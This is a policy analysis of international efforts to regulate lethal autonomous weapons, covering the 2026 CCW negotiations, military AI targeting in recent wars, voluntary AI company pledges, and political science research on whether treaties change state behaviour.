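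Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the end of 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has led the talks since 2017. The group is open to every party, and any of them can block its reports. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that accountability for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine.

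In 2023 the parties asked the group to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same document. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft, known as the rolling text, and revised it between sessions. The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The CCW's annual meeting in November 2025, which had agreed on a shortened format, lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project.

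Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew quickly in the last year. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). During one week of talks in March 2026 the number rose from over 40 to over 70, partly because a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but states would realistically miss that deadline, in den Bosch said in March (Al-Monitor, 2026).

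The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. It excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and timing. States are to keep such weapons under responsible human command. They should limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and be able to switch the weapon off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too readily. This summary comes from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the UN documents.

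These limits on operations go further than the 2019 principles, but the report bans nothing new. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the parties that the group had only restated the general rules of war because it could not agree on prohibitions. A ban on weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict had wide support but was left out of the final text. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the UN's transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week later, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also calls the text incomplete, but good enough to start negotiations.

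### The October vote

A majority can pass a resolution in the UN General Assembly. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

Three years earlier, the same committee had passed the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, so the total has hardly changed, though the group of opponents has. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, and India voted against it but was not among the five opponents in 2026.

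By number of supporters, the norm has passed Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of about a third of all states. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts support midway through the November conference at roughly half the world's governments. But Finnemore and Sikkink added that some states matter more because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For autonomous weapons, these are the states that build the weapons, and the United States, Russia and Israel all oppose a binding instrument. The mine ban also went ahead without the largest military powers, but most of its early supporters had mines to give up. Most supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty don't have the weapon, so their votes are weak evidence of how they would behave if they did.

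### Four words in Geneva

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia held up the start in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and much of the work moved into closed meetings. The proposals differed in the legal force of the result and the time allowed.

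| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Formal meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | a non-binding text | first version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | a new protocol | draft by the 2027 meeting of the parties | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal for a protocol | a new protocol | draft by the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
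| Decision of 21 November | an instrument of undecided legal force | report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The 2028 protocol had clear majority support early in the week. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, described the last night of talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Supporters first gave up the word "protocol" for "an instrument". At about 2 a.m. the draft still required the group to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

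Under the UN's final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, the group is therefore to write an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", the same wording as in 2023. Its previous task was to list what an instrument might contain. The group must recommend in 2028 whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Its first session starts on 1 March 2027, and it will meet for 20 days in all, fewer than the seven states had wanted for 2027 alone. Any party can still block the recommendation, and can block it again when the parties vote on it.

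The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Thöni is right that the mandate is stronger than the last one, but the same forum's 2021 review conference had already told the group to "elaborate" possible measures.

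### What the governments want

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that governments can revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that careful use of autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. The five-year mandate it proposed would have run until the next review conference, in 2031.

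The CCW's history supports the point about flexibility. Its 1980 mine protocol left out most civil wars, and the parties took 16 years to revise it. Yet a 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war, and its short prohibition has needed no technical updates. A flexible text suits rules on testing and training, where the details will change. The case for flexibility is weaker for a simple ban, such as the one the ICRC proposes on machines that target people.

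Russia's position has changed less than its tactics. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. He also called the CCW the best forum for the subject and said discussing it elsewhere was counterproductive. That preference makes sense for a government that wants no treaty, because the CCW is the forum where it has a veto. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

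European governments disagree about how fast to move. Austria, Belgium and Ireland signed the seven-state proposal, and Norway helped lead the push for negotiations, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not settle what three years of talks had left unresolved. Britain wanted a new mandate that "can command broad support" and would preserve the September consensus, but it did not ask for a protocol. France and Germany have argued since 2022 for a two-tier approach that would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the others. The prohibition would add little by itself, since the law already forbids using such weapons.

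Peru was one of about 30 states that had called for a ban by 2020, and its ambassador had been nominated to chair the committee handling the subject in November. He told the preparatory meeting that the committee would also consider proposals for new protocols, but avoided saying which result he preferred. China welcomed the September report and asked for a mandate agreed by consensus. Since 2018 it has said it favours a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though it defines them so narrowly that the ban may cover no existing weapon.

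The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people, and restricts the rest. It called the November result a missed opportunity. Campaigners want much the same rules but are losing patience with the forum. Some of them, along with some former military officials, want willing states to negotiate elsewhere, as Norway did with cluster munitions in the Oslo Process.

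### Ukraine: the last few hundred metres

The war in Ukraine has given both armies a reason to automate more of the attack. A small attack drone usually depends on a video link to its pilot. Jamming can cut the link, and so can hills and buildings as the drone descends towards its target, which makes the last few hundred metres the hardest part of the flight. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. A chip on the drone then keeps the vehicle in the centre of the camera's view and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails.

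Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a research institute in Washington, wrote in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that such guidance can raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If those figures are even roughly right, no army facing jamming would readily give up this guidance. A human still chooses the target and the moment of attack, and under the September text's exclusion such a drone is probably not a lethal autonomous weapon.

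The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in October 2023 that its Scout drones had attacked Russian vehicles without an operator, on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, that searches for and selects targets by itself, using a commercial American processor. Both sources have an interest in their claims, since Saker sells the Scout and Ukraine is at war with Russia. Neither claim establishes how often drones have selected and attacked targets without an operator.

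The earliest claim of this kind came in 2021, when UN experts on Libya reported that forces there had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link to an operator. The report did not establish that a drone had killed anyone while operating without that link, and the drone's manufacturer said that an operator has to approve each attack.

### Gaza and Iran: people approving a machine's list

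The disputed systems in Gaza recommend targets but do not fire at them. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an account of Lavender, a program that rated residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six Israeli intelligence officers said that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to check that it was a man, although the army knew the program was wrong in about one case in ten.

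The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine every target independently. In both accounts a person approved each strike, but they differ on whether the approval involved any judgement. No outside body has had access to the records that could settle the question.

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 raised the same problem at greater speed. Palantir's Maven system, which gathers intelligence and proposes targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but many teams work in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a decision. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.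 Press reports citing American officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran on Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

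In both wars a person approved the target, so the human role meets the formal test. The systems whose role in recent killing is best documented therefore fall largely outside the scope of the Geneva talks. Their exclusion is debatable. A soldier who accepts a machine's suggestion after 20 seconds has more control than one who releases a drone to find and attack targets on its own, because he can refuse, but the difference in practice may be small.

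### Declarations on military AI

States that cannot agree on a treaty have signed several non-binding texts. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and about 58 states had endorsed it by late 2024. Its recommended measures include legal reviews, testing, senior oversight of the riskiest uses, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It does not require a human to approve each attack. The November 2023 version omitted the first version's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

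The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). At The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. At Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the declaration, Reuters reported, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Support fell as the declarations became more specific, including among the states whose conduct matters most.

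The clearest and narrowest commitment came on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had already promised this in 2022, so only China's commitment was new. The statement includes no means of verification, and it leaves each government free to use AI in the warning systems that would inform the decision. The promise is easy to keep because no nuclear power is known to want a machine to make that choice. It would still be useful to have on record if an aide ever proposed breaking it.

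### Company pledges on frontier AI

Governments have mostly asked frontier AI companies to make promises. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which commits them to cooperate on understanding the risks. It is hard to imagine conduct that would clearly break that commitment. The companies' pledges are more specific, so they are easier to check.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, to let outsiders report weaknesses, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on their public disclosures.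 The average score was about 53 per cent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent. The average for protecting weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

The scores reflect only what companies published, and a company may guard its weights well without saying so, so the security figure is probably too low. The average over 16 companies also has Simmons's denominator problem, since several signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, don't build frontier models. Still, many companies had not taken the easy step of showing that they had kept their commitments.

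At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Four more companies signed later. METR, which evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies in 2025.

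The Seoul pledge has also led to a dispute over what counts as a breach. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published safety details only some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitment to transparency, and the company said it had kept its promises. The pledge sets no deadline for publishing test results, so either position could be defended.

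The newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, sets deadlines. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has appointed an auditor in time. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor checks anything useful, especially as the first deadline falls a month before the standards are due. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline does not break the law.

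### What would count as a breach

Measuring how long states take to follow a norm requires a breach that observers can recognise, and for autonomous weapons that depends on the definition. The ICRC defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. This covers air-defence guns that navies have used since the 1980s, and the ICRC has described landmines as a rudimentary case. British military doctrine in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for a machine able to understand a commander's intent, which no weapon could then do. In a 2022 paper, China listed five features of an unacceptable weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started. Dozens of states would already be in breach of a norm based on the ICRC's definition, while one based on China's might never be breached, since no army wants a weapon it cannot stop.

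The September text settles some of this, but its terms "target" and "intervention" are ambiguous. Suppose a pilot marks a truck, but the drone loses sight of it behind some trees and locks on to a second truck. The pilot decided to attack and chose the time, but the machine picked the vehicle. Or suppose an officer orders drones to destroy any tank inside a square kilometre over the next hour. Armies have long fired artillery at areas on similar orders. The officer has limited the type of target, the area and the duration, in line with the text, but the drones choose each tank they attack.

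Software also weakens the evidence. A drone that needs a pilot's approval to attack can be switched to attacking by itself through an update or a change of setting. Its wreck would contain a camera and a processor, but these also serve for navigation, so they would not show whether a person or the software chose the target. That information is in logs held by the accused army. OPCW laboratories could at least identify the tear gas used in Ukraine, though not who had dropped it, but no comparable test exists for whether software made the decision to attack.

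There is also no stockpile of autonomous weapons to count. Inspectors could watch chemical agent go into the destruction plants, and the parties to the cluster munitions ban could report how many submunitions they had destroyed. A government that deletes a targeting program may keep a copy, and the drones that ran it remain legal and useful without it. States could declare their systems or let inspectors test them, but the armies that rely on them have reason to refuse, because access to the software would show others how to deceive it.

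The remaining source of evidence is admissions by manufacturers, who now advertise autonomy, and by officers, who talk about it, partly because no rule forbids it. They may be less open once there is a ban. Russia and Syria, for example, denied cluster munition attacks that investigators had documented. States could therefore appear to comply quickly with a treaty prohibiting autonomous attacks on people because nobody can confirm the breaches.

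The CCW could adopt a binding protocol under the November mandate in 2028 at the earliest. Even if no state used a forbidden weapon after adoption, the protocol's lag could not count as ended before 2033 under the five-year rule.

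## What statistical studies find about treaties and compliance

When a treaty's parties stop using a weapon, the treaty may have changed their behaviour, or they may have joined because they already meant to stop. It is rarely possible to tell which from the history of a single weapon, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. Political scientists have therefore compared large numbers of states and treaties. Most of their data concern money, trade, human rights and the environment, where yearly figures exist, so the results apply to weapons only by analogy. The few studies of arms control agreements mainly explain which states join, not how they behave afterwards.

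### Easy treaties and high compliance

The international lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law". In *On Compliance*, the American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) noted that people often repeated this remark but nobody had supplied evidence for it, and that such evidence would be hard to produce. For example, Iraq respected its borders with Turkey and Jordan but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to weigh its compliance against its violations.

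Chayes and Chayes adopt the working assumption that states tend to comply with treaties, and they give reasons why this is plausible. Officials are short of time, and following an existing rule takes less of it than reassessing the rule's merits every year. A government need not join a treaty that harms its interests, and it can shape the text during negotiations. An official who proposes an outright violation has to persuade colleagues whose job is to carry out the rule.

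On this view most breaches are not deliberate. The wording may be vague, the government may lack money or skilled staff, or social and economic conditions may change. The remedies are better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing. Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use. Their account closely fits the late destruction of American and Russian chemical weapons and the other members' decision to manage the delay, but it does not fit Syria's gas attacks and false declaration.

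In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that compliance is usually high but deny that this shows treaties do not need enforcement. They imagine a school board member who finds that her district's orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than those in another district but play no more wrong notes at concerts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, and seldom spend years negotiating rules that they expect to break. This creates a selection problem, because existing treaties and their members are not a random sample and good behaviour under a treaty may reflect how states chose it.

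Downs and colleagues call a treaty "deep" if it requires states to depart a long way from what they would have done without it. They use a model of two states with tariffs of 100 per cent to show why depth calls for enforcement. Both states gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more for a while by cheating. If the other state responds by suspending the treaty for T periods, cheating does not pay as long as

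gain from cheating once ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) × benefit of the treaty per period

where δ is the weight that a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. At δ = 0.95 the sum in brackets is about 1.9 for a two-period suspension and 19 for a permanent one. The gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperation as the agreed cuts get larger. In the model, a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent, but even a permanent one cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. States with no means of punishing each other would therefore write shallow treaties and keep them. High compliance with little enforcement is what Downs and colleagues would expect too, so it cannot decide between them and Chayes and Chayes.

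The record of arms control gives some support to the argument of Downs and colleagues. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at what the two sides already had or were building. Its successor of 1979 would have allowed their nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. The START treaty of 1991 required cuts of about 40 per cent in warheads, but the Soviet political system was collapsing at the time, and Downs and colleagues doubt that the treaty caused the whole change. The most ambitious earlier treaty, which the main naval powers signed in Washington in 1922, had many deliberate violations. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over their limit, and the Japanese cruiser Atago was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced.

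Depth is hard to measure, however, because it requires guessing what states would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this from the situation at signing or the trend before it, but call both estimates crude. Depth also varies among a treaty's members. Under the ban on cluster munitions, Britain had to give up two weapons it had wanted to keep, while the 70 parties without stocks had none to give up.

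### Screening and constraining

The best-known attempt to separate a treaty's influence from selection concerns Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A state that accepts the article promises not to restrict ordinary payments abroad, such as payments for imports. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that states that had accepted it were much less likely to impose restrictions, even after she allowed for measurable differences such as economic growth. She argued that once a government had made the promise, imposing restrictions would damage its reputation.

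In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) reanalysed Simmons's data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. A treaty constrains its members if they behave better than they would have outside it, and only screens them if they would have behaved well anyway. Von Stein compares a study that ignores this difference to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug.

The timing suggested screening, meaning that the states that signed were those already inclined to comply. The share of future signatories with restrictions dropped from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before they signed, and from then on they behaved no differently from states that had already signed. IMF practice encourages this pattern because officials usually urge a member to accept Article VIII only after it has lifted most of its restrictions.

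Some differences between states, such as a finance minister's belief in open markets, do not appear in any data. Von Stein therefore used three equations, for whether a state signs, whether a signatory restricts payments and whether a non-signatory does. Each has a remainder that stands for everything the data miss. Ordinary regression assumes that the remainders are unrelated, but Von Stein estimated a correlation of –0.53, on a scale from –1 to 1, between those for signing and for signatories' restrictions. States that were more likely to sign than the data predicted thus also tended to be less likely to restrict payments than predicted, regardless of the treaty's effect. For non-signatories the correlation was –0.34, which could be due to chance.

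Her estimate of the treaty's effect was much smaller than Simmons's. Restrictions appear in 26 per cent of signatories' yearly records and 76 per cent of other members', and the first row of the table is the simple difference between these shares, 50 percentage points.

| Comparison | How much less likely signatories were to impose restrictions |
|---|---|
| All signatories and all other members, no adjustment | 50 percentage points |
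| Simmons's original estimate | up to 27 points |
| von Stein, first year after a state lifts its restrictions | 13 points |
| von Stein, later years | almost no difference |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matched states | close to 27 points |

The last row comes from *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* by Simmons and Hopkins (2005), a reply in the same issue of the journal. They argue that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that joins sincerely may later be tempted to break the rules, and its promise then gives it a reason not to. The early drop in restrictions may also be an effect of the treaty, if governments change their policies before joining so that they can comply.

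Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical flaw in von Stein's signing equation. One variable could equal 1 only for states that had already signed, and with such a variable the method's estimates do not converge on the correct values, however much data there is. When they reran her model, allowing for hidden factors lowered the estimated effect by only about four points. Most of the gap between her result and Simmons's came from other choices, especially how each allowed for the time since a state's last restriction. Simmons and Hopkins then used matching, which compares each signatory with a non-signatory that resembles it in the recorded data.

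Matching deals well with recorded differences but cannot remove the hidden ones that worried von Stein. Even with three decades of yearly data on one article of one treaty, which is better data than any weapons treaty has, the estimates range from almost nothing to about 27 points.

The IMF case also differs from weapons treaties because IMF officials discourage states from signing too early, while any government can join the cluster munitions ban whenever it likes. Even so, von Stein's conclusion that a commitment does little to constrain a state once the conditions behind it change fairly describes the five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

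In a later review, *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, Simmons (2010) linked screening to the difficulty of joining a treaty and constraining to the consequences of breaking it. A demanding requirement for joining, such as a legislative supermajority, keeps out half-hearted governments. The prospect of retaliation or a damaged reputation can restrain a government after it has joined. She also warned that studies comparing ratifiers with non-ratifiers may underestimate a treaty's effect, because states outside it may adopt its norm as well. In such a comparison, the long American pause in using antipersonnel mines would make the mine treaty look less effective, although campaigners for the treaty probably contributed to the pause.

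### Eighty-two studies combined

"International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects", published in 2022 by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, is the broadest test. Over ten years they searched 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties with more than two members. Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that they could combine 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, in a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies). The studies measured outcomes ranging from child labour to pollution, so the team converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. A z-statistic also grows with the number of observations, so a high one may not mean a large change in behaviour.

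Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable ones. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst result and was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, suggest that repressive governments may have signed it for diplomatic rewards, knowing that breaking it would have few consequences for them.

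The finding on security treaties is weak evidence against weapons bans. The 53 treaties cover six fields, fewer than nine per field on average, and Poirier and Hoffman accept that researchers have studied many treaties too little to show a benefit. The average for a field is also a poor guide to any one treaty, since a ban on atmospheric tests and an agreement on arms exports could have quite different effects.

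Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with larger effects. A treaty counted as having enforcement if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial penalty or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, probably because trading partners can respond to violations by raising tariffs and investors can move their money elsewhere.

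The link between enforcement and compliance may be partly a selection effect. Governments that are serious about a rule are more willing to accept penalties for breaking it, and they might have complied just as well without them. Weapons treaties also offer few examples of enforcement. In the closest one, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's vote in 2021, but this did not lead Syria to declare its chemical weapons accurately.

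The team found larger effects in studies that measured a treaty's impact from signature. According to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, effects were much smaller when measured from ratification, and there were none when measured from entry into force. Hoffman and Poirier infer that negotiations, with the press and campaigners watching, influence governments more than the legal steps that follow.

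Von Stein's results suggest another explanation. If governments sign at about the time they change their minds, behaviour will improve around signature even if the negotiations had no influence. The choice of baseline can also hide a treaty's effect. If a state lays 100 mines a year before signing a ban, 40 after signing it and 38 after ratifying it, a study that starts at ratification would find almost no effect, although the treaty may have caused the entire drop. The timing result is therefore poor evidence that ratification is useless, but it supports measuring the lag from a treaty's adoption, because measuring from entry into force would miss much of the change.

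The team also found that treaties negotiated by fewer states tended to have larger effects, especially when fewer than about five took part. They suggest that consensus among many governments weakens the text. Of the six weapons norms, only the 1963 test ban was negotiated by so few states.

### Reciprocity in war

Armies at war have no court to impose penalties quickly, but they can retaliate. In a 2007 study of the interstate wars of the twentieth century, the political scientist James Morrow found that each side's compliance with the laws of war tended to follow the other's, and did so more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. According to Simmons's review, Morrow reasons that a precise treaty supports reciprocity by making clear what counts as a violation and how far the other side may go in response.

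Joint ratification seems to help when both sides have weapons they could hold back, as the European armies did with gas in the Second World War. Iran and Iraq were both parties to the Geneva Protocol, but this gave Iran much less protection against Iraq.

Reciprocity also makes it hard to tell whether treaties cause restraint. Two states that expect to fight each other and fear retaliation have good reason both to ratify a treaty and to obey it, so that fear may explain some of the link between joint ratification and restraint.

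### Which states ratify weapons treaties

Karlas (2023), in *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, studied ratification of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Ratification patterns may help show how members and non-members differ from the start. By 2022, 125 of 197 eligible states had joined the 1980 convention, the oldest of the three, while 164 had joined the mine treaty and 110 the cluster munitions treaty. The time states had to join therefore does not explain much of the difference in membership.

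Karlas used survival analysis, which keeps states that have not ratified yet in the data as unfinished cases. The central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that a state which has not ratified so far will do so in the coming year:

hazard in year t = states that ratify in year t ÷ states still outside at the start of year t

If 100 states are outside a treaty at the start of a year and eight ratify during that year, the hazard is 8 per cent. If the hazard stayed at 8 per cent a year, half the states would ratify within about eight years. At 4 per cent, it would take about 17 years. When researchers write that a factor delays ratification, they mean that it lowers the hazard.

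Karlas argues that democracies join treaties more readily, as do states in regions where many others have ratified, while an insecure environment prevents or delays ratification. How much security a state would lose under a particular treaty can strengthen or weaken these influences. He points out that persuasion by campaigners cannot explain why some states joined and others did not, because all states were exposed to the same worldwide campaigns. Price's account of how the landmine campaign succeeded could still be right, but it would not explain these differences between states.

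Insecurity is the most important factor to consider when comparing a treaty's parties with other states. If threatened states tend to stay outside, the parties' short lag for cluster munitions partly reflects who joined. Karlas's study covers only ratification, not whether states behaved differently afterwards.

### Verification and the ratification gap

Two teams at a research event in April 2026 used a database of 128 arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, examines the ratification gap, the share of an agreement's signatories that have not ratified it. The gap was 28 per cent for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 27 per cent for the Outer Space Treaty and 25 per cent for the Arms Trade Treaty. It was 100 per cent for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran,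 which its negotiators designed so that it would not need US Senate approval.

The team tested whether the gap depended on how many verification methods an agreement had, whether it had procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether it had two members or many. None had a statistically significant relationship with the gap, though agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. The team suspects that domestic politics matters more, and cites the two-thirds majority that the US Senate requires for treaties. That explanation comes from individual cases and earlier research, because the database does not record domestic politics.

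This analysis took two days, and its null result cannot rule out a modest effect, because it covers 128 agreements and a handful of them account for most of the gap. The measure also leaves out states that never sign. India's refusal to sign the comprehensive test ban, for example, adds nothing to that treaty's gap. Strict verification might keep reluctant governments from signing, which would make the gap look smaller.

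Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted the same agreements, which date from 1817 to 2021, by type of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body inspects. At lower levels, states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with each other. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements have no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

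Wan and colleagues take the 40 per cent as a sign of fragility. They may be right, but Downs and colleagues would add that states have little reason to inspect a promise that nobody has to give up anything to keep. Counting agreements also gives a small regional pact the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors are still at work. The fall in new verified agreements therefore doesn't mean that fewer weapons are under inspection.

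### Where the findings conflict

Hoffman's team found that enforcement is associated with larger effects, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that treaty design does not predict ratification. These results are compatible because enforcement could make members behave better without changing how many signatories ratify.

Whether a state has ratified a treaty often doesn't match whether it follows the treaty's rules. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and continued to use chlorine as a weapon. China and the United States have never ratified the comprehensive test ban, but neither has had a confirmed nuclear test since the treaty's adoption. Syria would therefore count as a success in a study of ratification and a failure in a study of behaviour, while China and the United States would count the other way round.

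The disagreement over transparency is harder to resolve. Chayes and Chayes expected much from it, but the meta-analysis found no benefit. This may be partly because better oversight exposes more breaches, a bias that also affects measured lags.

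## What the faster cases had in common

Statistical studies contain too little data on weapons to show which features of a ban make states follow it sooner. Comparing the six norms directly also has weaknesses, but it can rule out some explanations.

### The six norms side by side

| Norm | Adopted | Lag for parties, in years | Lag for all states, in years | Relapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear tests in the atmosphere | 1963 | 0 | 17 | none |
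| No nuclear tests anywhere | 1996 | 0 | 21 | one, North Korea in 2006 |
| No cluster munitions | 2008 | 0, unless Mali used them in 2026 | at least 18, still open | none |
| No antipersonnel mines | 1997 | at least 28, still open (14 on the strictest proof) | at least 28, still open | one among parties, Yemen in 2011 |
| No possession of chemical weapons | 1992 | at least 34, still open | at least 34, still open | none |
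| No use of chemical weapons | 1925 | at least 99, still open | at least 99, still open | at least two, in 1963 and 2013 |

The all-states lag has ended only for the two bans on nuclear testing. The cluster munitions ban could still have a shorter lag than the comprehensive test ban, at 18 years, if no government used the weapon after 2026. This is unlikely, because five governments used it in the year to mid-2026. The minimum figures for the four norms whose lag has not ended do not show which is slowest, because those norms are between 18 and 101 years old.

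Three norms have a lag of zero for their parties, but states that join a ban early often had little need for the weapon. The all-states lag is therefore the better test of a predictor (a feature that might go with a short lag). The scores below are judgements about the main possessors in the years around adoption, and another reader might score several differently.

| Predictor | Atmospheric tests | All nuclear tests | Cluster munitions | Mines | Chemical stocks | Use of gas |
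|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | no | partly | partly | partly | yes | partly |
| Substitute available | yes | for the older nuclear powers | for rich air forces | partly | yes | partly |
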